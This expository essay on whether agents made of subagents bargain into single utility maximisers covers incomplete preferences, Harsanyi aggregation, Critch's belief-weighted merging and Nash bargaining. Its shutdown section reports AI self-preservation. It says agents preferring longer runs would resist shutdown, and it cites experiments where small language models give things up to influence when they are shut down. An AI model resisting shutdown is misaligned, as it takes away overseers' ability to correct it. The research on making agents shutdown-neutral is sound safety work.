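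That last judgement now looks wrong, since DeepSeek-V3 and many other leading open models use this design. But their success gives Ngo's argument little support, because developers train all the experts together to reduce the same error. The heads in Osband and colleagues' game-playing program likewise all estimated the same score.

### Where the two views converge

Ngo did not try to settle the dispute over machine learning, because the two sides' intuitions seemed too far apart, but agreed that the two pictures converge in the limit. The chess program Stockfish will play a move that defies all ordinary chess sense when it has calculated enough continuations to justify confidence that the move works. An agent that could plan that precisely in the real world could safely overrule a part with unexplained misgivings, and AIXI would be a useful model of it. Ngo places this level of ability well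 beyond what Ngo would call superintelligence, and expects the coalitional picture to describe agents below it, even those far more capable than humans.

That point may be further away than the comparison with chess suggests. Stockfish's developers gave it the exact rules of chess, but an agent in the real world has to learn how the world works, and even AIXI can fail to do that if it starts with a dogmatic prior.

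Wyeth asked whether coalitions were just a good way to build something that approximates an agent with beliefs and goals. Wyeth would have found that plausible, but Ngo said no. Ngo thinks nobody knows what it would mean for a realistic agent to approximate the ideal, because the standard account of beliefs and goals doesn't cover learning new concepts.

Wyeth later moved closer to Ngo's view, becoming increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence. Its guarantees usually assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, which may never hold for an agent that is a small part of the world and has limited time to compute. Wyeth came to regard Bayesian learning as one of several ways to combine expert advice, and to see advantages in methods whose experts predict only some things. These experts resemble Ngo's parts, which have separate concepts, but they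 need no aims of their own. Wyeth was still not convinced that coalitional agency was the right direction.

By February 2026, Wyeth and Ngo were arguing about what sort of theory to look for. Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (2026) compares agency to life, which has general principles such as evolution but takes many forms that work in different ways. Wyeth thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents but doubts an equally clean theory exists for agents with limited computing power. Ngo expects a better theory and sees the current one's problems as clues to it, like the problems in physics before Einstein. Ngo has also said coalitional agency needs much more mathematics before it can be a meaningful theory.

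### Cells, organs and colonies

Ngo has cited multicellular animals as agents made of smaller agents, their cells. Wyeth answers that bodies consist of many cells because of a physical limit on cell size, not because this leads to good decisions. If a cell doubles in width, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so it has half as much surface per unit of volume for taking in food and getting rid of waste. Computers don't face this limit, and transistors are not agents.

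Some levels of a body also look more agent-like than others. Wyeth credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with observing that a kidney seems less like an independent agent than a cell does. At a still smaller scale, according to Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds*, networks of genes and proteins can learn by association, as Pavlov's dogs did. But a learned association is a heuristic and need not involve an aim. If learning by association were enough to make something a subagent, subagents would be so common that finding them would tell us little about how the whole behaves.

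Wyeth's example is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some form its float, and others sting prey, digest food or reproduce. They are so specialised that none can survive alone. Wyeth argues that the colony is best understood as one ordinary agent because its members cooperate so closely. Wyeth also argues that tight coalitions generally turn their members into parts of a machine.

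However, the members of a man o' war all grow from a single fertilised egg and have the same genes, so they have little reason to conflict. Honeybees are a harder test because workers can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, and other workers eat most of these eggs. The colony forages and defends itself as a unit, as Wyeth would expect, but the conflict inside it has never gone away. Similarly, in Ngo's political example, the United States began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the benefits of central power. But its founders had to work with states that already had separate interests, while the designer of an AI system may be able to avoid creating parts with such interests.

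*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) makes a more general argument for independent parts. Bennett distinguishes distributing work from delegating control. A computing job can run on many chips, but a chip removed from the machine doesn't go on pursuing the job's objective. Cells do pursue goals at their own scale, such as staying alive. Bennett defines intelligence as how efficiently a system adapts, and proves within a mathematical model that inflexible lower levels limit how adaptable the higher levels can be.

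In the same model, the parts count as a collective only if there is at least one policy that all of them can follow. Suppose one part can follow policies 1 to 3, another 2 to 4, and another 3 to 5. They can all follow policy 3. If a rule from above forbids the first part from using policy 3, that part can still cooperate with the second on policy 2, but the three no longer have a policy in common. Bennett compares this break-up to cancer, purely as an analogy. The model supports giving parts room to adapt, but it gives no reason to want their aims to conflict.

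### Structure and behaviour

Wyeth stresses that Ngo's theory is a true rival to expected utility only if it predicts different behaviour. The subagents must be substantial enough to negotiate, and their compromise must decide what the agent does. A brain made of slightly agent-like neurons doesn't qualify if together they implement an ordinary agent with one set of goals. Many claims in this debate don't meet that standard.

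| Claim | Structure or behaviour? | Could it be true of an ideal expected utility maximiser? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has several models whose concepts do not translate into one another | Structure | Yes, if it weighs their predictions by past success |
| Specialised parts do most of the work | Structure | Yes |
| The agent drops a plan because of an alarm that it cannot explain | Behaviour | Yes, because the alarm is evidence |
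| Agents that learn the same facts in a different order end up with different goals | Behaviour | No, if they started with the same beliefs and utility function |
| A part hides useful evidence in order to keep its influence | Behaviour | No, because this makes the agent's decisions worse |

Ngo thinks a goal can gain influence early and keep it after cleverer subagents appear, as childhood goals still affect adults. If so, the order in which an agent learns things should affect its later behaviour. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach the same conclusions whatever order the evidence came in. But ordinary neural networks also depend on the order of their training, partly because new learning can overwrite old. An effect of order would therefore be evidence that an agent is not an ideal maximiser, but it would not show that the agent is a coalition.

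Checking whether a part hides evidence would better show if it is merely a component. An experimenter could give the part some information that would help the agent but reduce the part's influence, and other information that would help both the agent and the part. A mere component should pass on the two kinds equally often.

Animals already provide some evidence about behaviour. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, an older post that describes itself as low-confidence speculation, notes that mammals seem to value play and friendship for their own sake, although both probably evolved because they aided survival and reproduction. Intense selection for one outcome thus produced several drives, which is some evidence against Wyeth's expectation that optimisation unifies an agent's parts. Still, a single utility function can give weight to both play and friendship. To rule out such a function, we would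 need to see an animal trade them off inconsistently, for example by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Ngo's predictions also require the coalition to last. Wyeth suspects it wouldn't, because the subagents could pick one of themselves at random to take charge, and the agent would then behave like a single maximiser. Ngo replied that this would be a very poor bargain. Suppose one subagent cares about speed and another about safety, and each gets 10 if it takes charge and 0 if the other does. Choosing at random gives each an average of 5, so both would prefer a compromise that gives each 8. But an agent that maximised the sum of the two scores would choose the same compromise, since its total is 16 rather than 10. So even a lasting coalition may behave like an agent with one utility function.

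## Will subagents with different preferences bargain their way to a single utility function?

The subagents that cared about speed and safety both did better by compromising than by picking one of them at random to be in charge. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in 2019 that a committee of subagents can keep making sensible choices without ever having a single utility function, but argued in 2023 that the members would sign contracts that give them one.

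The dispute concerns incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose someone can't decide between a job as an accountant and a job as a musician. If they valued the two equally, an extra dollar a year for the accountant would make them prefer that job. For most people it wouldn't, so the two jobs are unranked rather than tied.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

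*Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to plain pizza, and likes pizza with both toppings best. It has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, and keeps whichever it has. Nobody can use a money pump on this agent, because its preferences contain no cycle.

We can describe a system with two subagents as a committee in which one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushroom. Plain pizza scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and both toppings (1, 1), with the pepperoni lover's score first. Each member vetoes any swap that lowers its own score, so the committee will swap pepperoni for both toppings, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

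Wentworth showed that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. The minimum number of members is called the order dimension of the preferences. An agent that ranks everything needs only one member, whose scores are an ordinary utility function. The pizza agent needs two, and would need three with a third topping. But more gaps in the preferences don't always require more members. Two are enough for an agent with ten options and no preference between any of them. One member ranks the options from first to tenth and the other ranks them from tenth to first, so every swap makes one of them worse off.

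Wentworth's main real example was a financial market. Markets are very hard to exploit, but in general no utility function describes what a market will buy, because wealth moves between the traders as they trade. Suppose one trader favours gold and another favours shares. If early luck makes the gold trader rich, the two together will hold more gold than if the luck had gone the other way, even if prices end up the same. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state that an outsider can't see from prices alone. The traders won't give their wealth to one another, so the market has no preference between distributions and keeps the one it has.

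Wentworth suspected that people are similar, and bet that if an AI could work out someone's preferences from a complete brain scan, it would find several optimisers negotiating with each other.

### The pizza contract

The researcher Nate Soares convinced Wentworth that this picture was incomplete, because traders can sign contracts about their future behavior as well as swap goods. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) developed the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* using their own tastes in pizza. They have to share one pizza, and occasionally someone offers to replace it with another kind, but either of them can veto the swap.

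| Pizza | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom or pepperoni to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap in the other direction.

No single utility function fits these choices. The pair never trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so a utility function would have to give both toppings the same value. The same is true of anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, although both people prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when, as here, one option is preferred to another and a third is unranked against both.

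Each of them could give up one veto. Wentworth would allow trades from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would allow trades from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they start with mushroom on 50 evenings and anchovy on another 50, and get one offer each evening. The offer is pepperoni 60% of the time, anchovy 20% and cheese 20%.

| Agreement | Evenings ending with mushroom | With anchovy | With pepperoni | Wentworth's average utility | Lorell's average utility |
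|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 50 | 30 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Both give up one veto | 10 | 30 | 60 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Wentworth gives up one veto, and Lorell has a one-in-three chance of doing so | 10 | 50 | 40 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Lorell would refuse the second agreement, because pepperoni offers are so common that too much anchovy disappears. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding chance. As soon as they sign, a random draw decides whether each of them gives up the veto, and they set the two probabilities so that anchovy stays exactly as common as before.

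In this example, Wentworth's concession turns 10 mushroom evenings into anchovy evenings. Lorell's would turn 30 anchovy evenings into pepperoni evenings, or 10 on average if it has a one-in-three chance of being made. Together, the concessions replace mushroom with pepperoni on an average of 10 evenings, which both of them like. Some probabilities always make the two effects on anchovy cancel out, because Wentworth's concession makes anchovy more common, Lorell's makes it rarer, and both effects grow smoothly with the probabilities.

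Whichever way the draw goes, a single utility function fits the choices that follow. If Lorell gave up the veto, the order from most to least preferred is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If Lorell kept it, pepperoni and anchovy can have the same utility, higher than mushroom's.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, since the members can gain by signing a contract that removes the pattern. Preferences without the pattern are stable and amount to a utility function, because the options fall into groups that the agent can rank from worst to best. The members still have to bargain over which utility function they get. In the example, both would be better off with a contract that has Lorell concede with any probability between one in six and two in three. If the argument is right, a coalition of subagents would eventually become a single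 maximiser.

### An agent that looks ahead

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the loss comes from the vetoes, not from the gaps in the preferences. Suppose the pair have mushroom and know that someone will offer them anchovy for it, and then pepperoni for the anchovy. If each member has a veto, the pair refuse the first swap and keep mushroom, though both prefer pepperoni.

Thornley proposed another way to choose, called the Caprice Rule. The agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another one leads to a result at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, and it picks freely among the rest. In this case it rejects keeping the mushroom, because it could have pepperoni. It accepts the anchovy and then either stops there or goes on to pepperoni. It loses nothing, needs no contract, and still has no preference between anchovy and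 pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell had noticed it was odd that the members in their example ignore the future whenever they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They suggested that this could describe an agent whose preferences a designer or evolution had fixed in advance. Thornley agreed that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but argued that the agent would have no reason to do so itself. It can avoid the loss by following the Caprice Rule if it foresees the offers, and otherwise it never learns that it missed anything.

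Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley's rule can handle this too, if the agent compares plans by the probability of each result. In the example of the 100 evenings, the plan with a one-in-three draw is better for both people than keeping both vetoes, though no fixed plan is. An agent that plans ahead and can randomize would therefore reject the double veto without any contract between subagents.

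In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proved a more general result. Under Petersen's rule, an agent may follow any plan that its preferences allow now, unless that plan was strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen, and it never has to choose something it likes less. The result covers decisions under uncertainty and sequences of choices of any finite length. Wentworth and Lorell's summary of their argument, that avoiding such losses implies maximising utility, is therefore false as a general claim.

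### Does the agent complete its preferences anyway?

An agent that follows one of these rules might still come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. Suppose the agent trades pepperoni for anchovy and then gets an unexpected chance to trade the anchovy for mushroom. It has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, but it likes mushroom less than the pepperoni it gave up. It therefore has to refuse the second trade because of what it held earlier, although its preferences between the two toppings would allow either choice.

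Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen when the agent knows its possible options in advance, because it chose among whole plans at the start and was free to pick any acceptable one. Trammelling can happen when unforeseen options appear, but Petersen proved a limit to it. Suppose a job seeker can rank accounting jobs and can rank music jobs, but can't compare the two kinds. Surprise offers may rule out the worse jobs of each kind, but no number of offers will settle the choice between the best accounting job and the best music job.

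Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. Many plans may be acceptable at first, but once the agent picks one, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. The pizza example supports this objection. The plan with the one-in-three draw is an optimal plan for a single agent that assigns a utility of 0 to cheese, 4 to mushroom, 7 each to pepperoni and anchovy, and 12 to sausage. These numbers are Lorell's utilities counted twice plus Wentworth's counted once. Someone watching the agent carry out the plan couldn't distinguish it from a maximiser.

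Petersen answers that the same agent might choose differently next time. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. We could test whether it is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences by adding a little water to the bucket and repeating the choice. If the mule is indifferent, it will always go for the water, but if it has a gap, it may still go for the hay on some days.

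Both points can be true, because a gap may be invisible within one plan and show up only over many separate choices. How much this matters depends on whether the agent makes such choices one at a time or makes one plan for its whole life, as a very capable agent might.

Thornley also conceded that an agent may have no reason to keep its preference gaps, even though it can keep them without suffering losses. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because an agent that came to want something else would stop pursuing what it wants now. But an agent with no preference between two options loses nothing, by its present standards, if it starts to prefer one of them.

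### What could prevent a deal

Thornley's and Petersen's rules describe an agent that already chooses its plans as a single unit. Subagents with separate aims first have to agree on a plan, so Wentworth and Lorell's contracts are still relevant to them, and the question is how often such contracts would succeed.

The members may have different beliefs. Suppose Wentworth expects three anchovy offers for every pepperoni offer, while Lorell expects the reverse. Wentworth would sign only if Lorell's chance of giving up a veto were more than one and a half times Wentworth's own. Lorell would sign only if Lorell's chance were less than two-thirds of Wentworth's, so no pair of probabilities satisfies both members. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged this problem and noted that people with different beliefs can also make bets or sell each other insurance, which might make a deal possible again.

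Members may also hide what they want. If Lorell exaggerates a love of anchovy, Wentworth may offer better terms, but if Lorell exaggerates too much there will be no deal. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no complete solution when a buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves and can't be sure in advance that a trade would benefit both. No procedure will complete every worthwhile trade if both take part voluntarily, both do best by being honest, and no outsider adds money. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, even the best procedure completes a trade only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does.

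The theorem depends on private information, so it may not apply inside an AI system if the subagents can inspect one another. But inspection takes effort, as does drawing up and enforcing a contract. The pizza contract raised each person's average utility by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, so even a little effort could make it not worth signing.

Agreements are hardest to enforce when a choice is final. Suppose two castaways find a boat with room for one, and each can stop it from leaving. Both would gain by agreeing to toss a coin, because otherwise neither escapes. But the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and the winner would have no later trade to offer in return for keeping it. Subagents would be in a similar position before an irreversible decision, unless something outside them could enforce the result.

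Real markets suggest that these obstacles matter. According to Wentworth and Lorell, most economists deny that a typical market behaves like a single utility maximiser. If so, traders are missing possible gains, and anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge a share of them, which Wentworth and Lorell treat partly as a business opportunity. But the contracts may also be missing because they usually cost more than they are worth, in which case coalitions of subagents might last for a long time too.

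### Leaving an AI without a preference about shutdown

This dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI that doesn't resist being switched off. An agent that prefers a longer run to a shorter one has a reason to stop people from shutting it down, while one that prefers a shorter run has a reason to cause its own shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable agent would tend to fill in the missing preferences and might then start to resist shutdown.

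In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that agents of this kind, under some further conditions, never sacrifice performance merely to change how long they are likely to run. Suppose that blocking the off switch takes a minute of work. Whenever the shutdown comes, the agent would have achieved more by spending that minute on its task, so it prefers not to block the switch. Thornley has argued that trammelling wouldn't undo this, because it fills gaps in the agent's preferences without reversing existing ones. The protection is weaker if resisting doesn't take time from the task, for example because the agent has idle time.

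*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further than Thornley, arguing that incomplete preferences are necessary for safety.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues began to train such agents, using a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. Simple agents in small grid worlds learned to vary the length while still doing well at each length. But random choice alone is weak evidence of a gap, since an agent with only one goal also chooses at random if it uses Thompson sampling. A better test is whether the agent will give up something it values to get one length instead of another.

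Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, ran a test of this kind on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a situation unlike those in their training, the models could give something up to influence when shutdown would happen. The average probability that they did so fell from 0.62 before the training to 0.30 after it for Qwen, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on 1% of them for Qwen and almost none for Llama afterwards. The effect is large, but a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, and the trained models still did so fairly often.

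Neutrality can also make an agent perform worse. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a grid world in which an agent has two moves but can gain three more by pressing a button. A conventional agent presses the button whenever the extra moves let it collect more coins, but a neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it would gain. Thorstad thinks that existing arguments haven't shown shutdown resistance to be likely enough to justify this loss. Cullen and colleagues' tests also don't settle Wentworth and Lorell's prediction, because they measured what the models would give up to influence shutdown, not whether the gaps would last in an agent that could revise its own preferences.

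## What goal and beliefs does a merged agent have?

The pizza contract would give Wentworth and Lorell a single utility function, but they had to bargain over which of several possible functions it would be. Economists' standard answer is that a merged agent's goal should be a weighted sum of its members' goals. That answer assumes that the members agree about the facts, and some researchers reject it even when the members do agree.

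### Adding up the members' goals

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members are all expected utility maximisers. Suppose that the group is also an expected utility maximiser and that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Suppose too that the group prefers an option whenever all its members do, and is indifferent whenever they all are. For two members, the group's utility function must then be

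U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the members' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The theorem doesn't specify the weights.

A coin toss shows why the formula has to be a sum. Suppose one plan gives the two members utilities of 10 and 0, another gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives them 5 each. Tossing a coin between the first two plans gives each member 5 on average. Both members therefore find the toss as good as the third plan, and so must the group. The third plan's value to the group must then be halfway between the values of the other two. The same reasoning applies to every mixture of plans, so the formula can't include a bonus for equal shares.

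### Alice, Bob and ten cakes

Ngo objects that this leaves a merged agent with too few options. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes and value cake linearly, so the tenth is worth as much to them as the first. If the merged agent gives Alice a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4, ten cakes for Alice are worth 6, ten for Bob are worth 4, and an even split is worth 5, so Alice gets everything. Bob would get everything if his weight were larger. With equal weights, every division is worth 5, so the agent doesn't care how it divides the cakes, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give them all to Bob.

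Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide who gets the larger weight. But an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes, and the loser would have a strong reason to break the deal. Ngo thinks the underlying problem is that nothing in the merged agent protects Alice's and Bob's separate interests.

A commenter replied that Ngo hadn't taken linear utility seriously enough. Someone who values cake linearly should accept getting nothing half the time in return for slightly more than twice as much the other half. Suppose a budget buys ten cakes for whichever of two such people is cheaper to serve, but only four for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Always splitting the budget evenly gives each person either five cakes or two, an average of 3.5. Spending it all on the cheaper one gives each person either ten cakes or none, an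 average of 5. An agent that gives them equal weights will choose the second policy, and both people should welcome that before they know who will be cheaper to serve.

Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities doesn't always give one person everything. If each person's utility is the square root of their number of cakes, so each extra cake adds less utility, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 6.9 cakes and Bob about 3.1.

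Ngo agreed, but replied that such a deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Both people have a reason to lie about what their cake costs. If Bob learns that he will always be the more expensive one to serve, he has a reason to back out. An outsider, such as a friend of Alice's, might also interfere by offering the pair cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them. An agent that served whoever was cheaper would then spend Bob's money on Alice.

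### The argument from efficiency

Another commenter argued that Alice and Bob should merge into an expected utility maximiser whatever their preferences, because they shouldn't settle for a plan if another would be better for both of them. Economists call a plan Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for both, and every such plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. Critch (2017) gives a short proof in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

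We can draw each plan as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Since they can toss a biased coin to choose between any two plans, every point on the straight line between those plans is also available. The available points therefore form a shape with no dents. Through any point on its upper right edge, we can draw a straight line that has the whole shape on one side. The slope of that line gives weights for Alice's and Bob's utilities such that no available plan has a higher weighted sum than the plan at that point.

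With ten cakes and linear utilities, the edge is a straight line. If Alice and Bob's utilities have equal weights, every division on that line has the same weighted total, so they need another way to choose, such as a coin toss. With square-root utilities, the edge curves, and each pair of weights gives a single best division. The commenter expected realistic agents to be in this second situation and not need a coin.

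The argument works if the members can write a complete plan and make it binding. Ngo doubts that they can, because they would have to decide in advance what to do in every possible situation. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement. As Critch points out, a plan that serves one member and ignores the other is Pareto optimal, but nobody would expect the second member to agree to it.

### When the members disagree about facts

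Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members share the same probabilities. Critch shows what goes wrong when they don't, using the example of a robot that has to divide one cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot and gives green a 10% chance. Bob believes the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

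If the robot cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

No fixed weights produce this plan. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, the robot gives her the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below one-third, Bob gets the cake, and in between the robot cuts it in half. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two of these actions tie, but one person can expect at most 20 however the robot breaks the tie.

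Critch proved that a Pareto optimal agent must change the weights as it learns. It multiplies each member's starting weight by the probability that the member gave to what the agent has since observed. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated from that member's own beliefs. If the members have the same beliefs, their weights stay in the same proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

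For example, suppose two subagents start with equal weights. One forecasts an 80% chance of rain and the other 20%. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to add up to 1. If they make the same forecasts the next day and it rains again, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. If the second day is dry instead, the weights become equal again.

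This is the same arithmetic that a Bayesian uses to update hypotheses, but here it changes the agent's goal. A subagent that predicts badly loses influence over what the agent is trying to achieve, and if it gave zero probability to something that then happens, it permanently loses all its influence. In Thompson sampling, a hypothesis that predicts badly becomes less probable, but the agent's goal stays the same.

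The second subagent would agree to this because it thinks rain is unlikely and so expects to gain influence. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the arrangement to a bet on trivia. Two people who would never base a decision on the year of Michael Jackson's birth might still bet $100 on it. The person holding the money then needs to know the year to decide who gets paid.

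To someone watching the merged agent, its goal would therefore seem to change. If the first subagent cares about speed and the second about safety, the agent will favour speed after a wet week and safety after a dry one, even though neither subagent cares about the weather. The observer could describe this behaviour with one utility function only by making the value of speed depend on the weather.

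Critch's proof uses such a fiction, treating the merged agent as a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in, each with its own facts and its own correct goal. Critch suggests that people who behave roughly like this may feel as if they are discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

The theorem assumes that the members know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice didn't already know Bob's forecast, she should treat it as evidence and might change her own. The theorem doesn't ensure that members report their beliefs honestly, or that each does better in the merger than alone. Ngo still takes the result as a sign that subagents bargaining over how to make decisions would end up with something like a prediction market.

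### Multiplying instead of adding

Garrabrant instead prefers Nash bargaining, a formula the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The members choose the option with the highest product of their gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes and get none if they fail to agree. An even split scores 5 × 5 = 25, a split of six and four scores 24, and giving one person everything scores 0, so the even split wins even though both people value each additional cake equally.

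Maximizing the product also avoids having to compare utility scales. Doubling all of Alice's utilities doubles every product and leaves the order of the options unchanged, whereas in a sum it would double her influence. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that Garrabrant calls this approach "geometric" because the option with the highest product also has the highest geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

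Suppose there is only one cake and nobody can cut it. Giving it to either person scores 0, but tossing a coin gives each person half a cake on average and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The merged agent strictly prefers the toss to either outcome, which no expected utility maximiser can do.

This preference violates independence, one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Independence requires that if you find A and B equally good, replacing one with the other in a lottery doesn't change how good you find the lottery. Suppose A is "Alice gets the cake" and B is "Bob gets the cake". The agent finds them equally good because both score 0. But an even chance of A or B scores 0.25, and replacing A with B in that lottery makes B certain, which scores 0. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, accepts this consequence and rejects independence.

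The textbook chapter *Risk* describes the usual defence of such conditions, which is that an agent that violates them can be money-pumped. If the coin lands in Alice's favour, the agent's score drops to 0, so it would pay a little to toss again, and again after that. It can avoid this by treating the first toss as binding. Garrabrant thinks rational agents should be able to commit to fairness in this way.

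Defenders of independence can reply that the agent may care about fair procedures, so that a cake won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a cake that someone handed over. An ordinary utility function can then fit its choices. This is a reasonable description of a couple who care about fairness, but if we can always include the history of a choice in its outcome, almost no behaviour would violate independence.

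The Nash bargain differs more clearly from Harsanyi's formula when the options change. Every Nash bargain is Pareto optimal, so it maximises some weighted sum of utilities, but the weights depend on the available options. Suppose the budget buys ten cakes for Alice, twenty for Bob, or any proportional mixture. The Nash bargain gives Alice five and Bob ten, which maximises a weighted sum only if Alice's weight is twice Bob's. If the prices of their cakes are swapped, the weights are swapped too. An agent with fixed, equal weights would give all twenty cakes to whoever's cakes were cheaper.

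If each person is equally likely to be the cheaper one to serve, bargaining again each time gives each of them 7.5 cakes on average, while serving only the cheaper one gives each of them 10. A Nash bargain can also give them 10 if they make it once, in advance, and keep to it.

*Solving for the optimal work-life balance with geometric rationality* describes how Garrabrant applies this to two parts of one person, one that wants to improve the world and one that wants to play video games. In one version, the first part has two-thirds of the power, and there are five equally likely situations, in which an hour of work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good. The two parts agree to work all the time in the situations where an hour of work does 3 or more units of good, and to play all the time in the other two.

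Even a bargain made in advance works well only if the bargainers consider the right options. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes a case where Alice and Bob split some tokens evenly, although Bob values them much more. Both would do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice.

### Agents as probability distributions

So far, what a member wants has been separate from what it expects. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, combine the two. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability. The idea comes partly from active inference, a theory in neuroscience that treats a goal as a firm prediction that the agent acts to make true. It also reflects how developers train language models, by maximizing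 the log probability of the training text.

There are two common ways to merge such agents. Linear pooling averages their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, after raising each to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ ÷ Z

Here o is an outcome, β₁ and β₂ are weights that add up to 1, and Z is the rescaling factor. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so this is Harsanyi's weighted sum applied to the members' log probabilities. It also suits neural networks, because a language model gives each possible next word a score and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. Adding two sets of scores therefore multiplies the probabilities.

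Lee and colleagues say a member gains welfare if its average utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own. They prove that two members who disagree can't both gain if there are only two outcomes. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of the earlier rain forecasts, 0.8 and 0.2, gives rain a probability of 0.5. If we now treat those forecasts as wishes, each member's welfare falls by 0.416. If the members instead give rain 0.6 and 0.8, the pool gives it 0.71. The first member gains because the pool favours rain more strongly than that member does, but the second loses.

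With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. The table shows an example from the proof. Two members mostly favour the same outcome, but each has a side interest that the other strongly dislikes.

| | Shared favourite | First member's side interest | Second member's side interest | Average utility of each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.333 |
| Second member alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.333 |
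| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.204 |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.561 |

Multiplying the members' probabilities makes an outcome rare if either member gives it a very low probability, so both side interests nearly vanish. Linear pooling is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting it act, so each member must accept the other's side interest about one time in twenty. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off.

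Logarithmic pooling doesn't always help either. Some members are so firmly committed to different outcomes that no choice of weights benefits them all. And if a member that gains is itself made of subagents, some of those subagents may lose.

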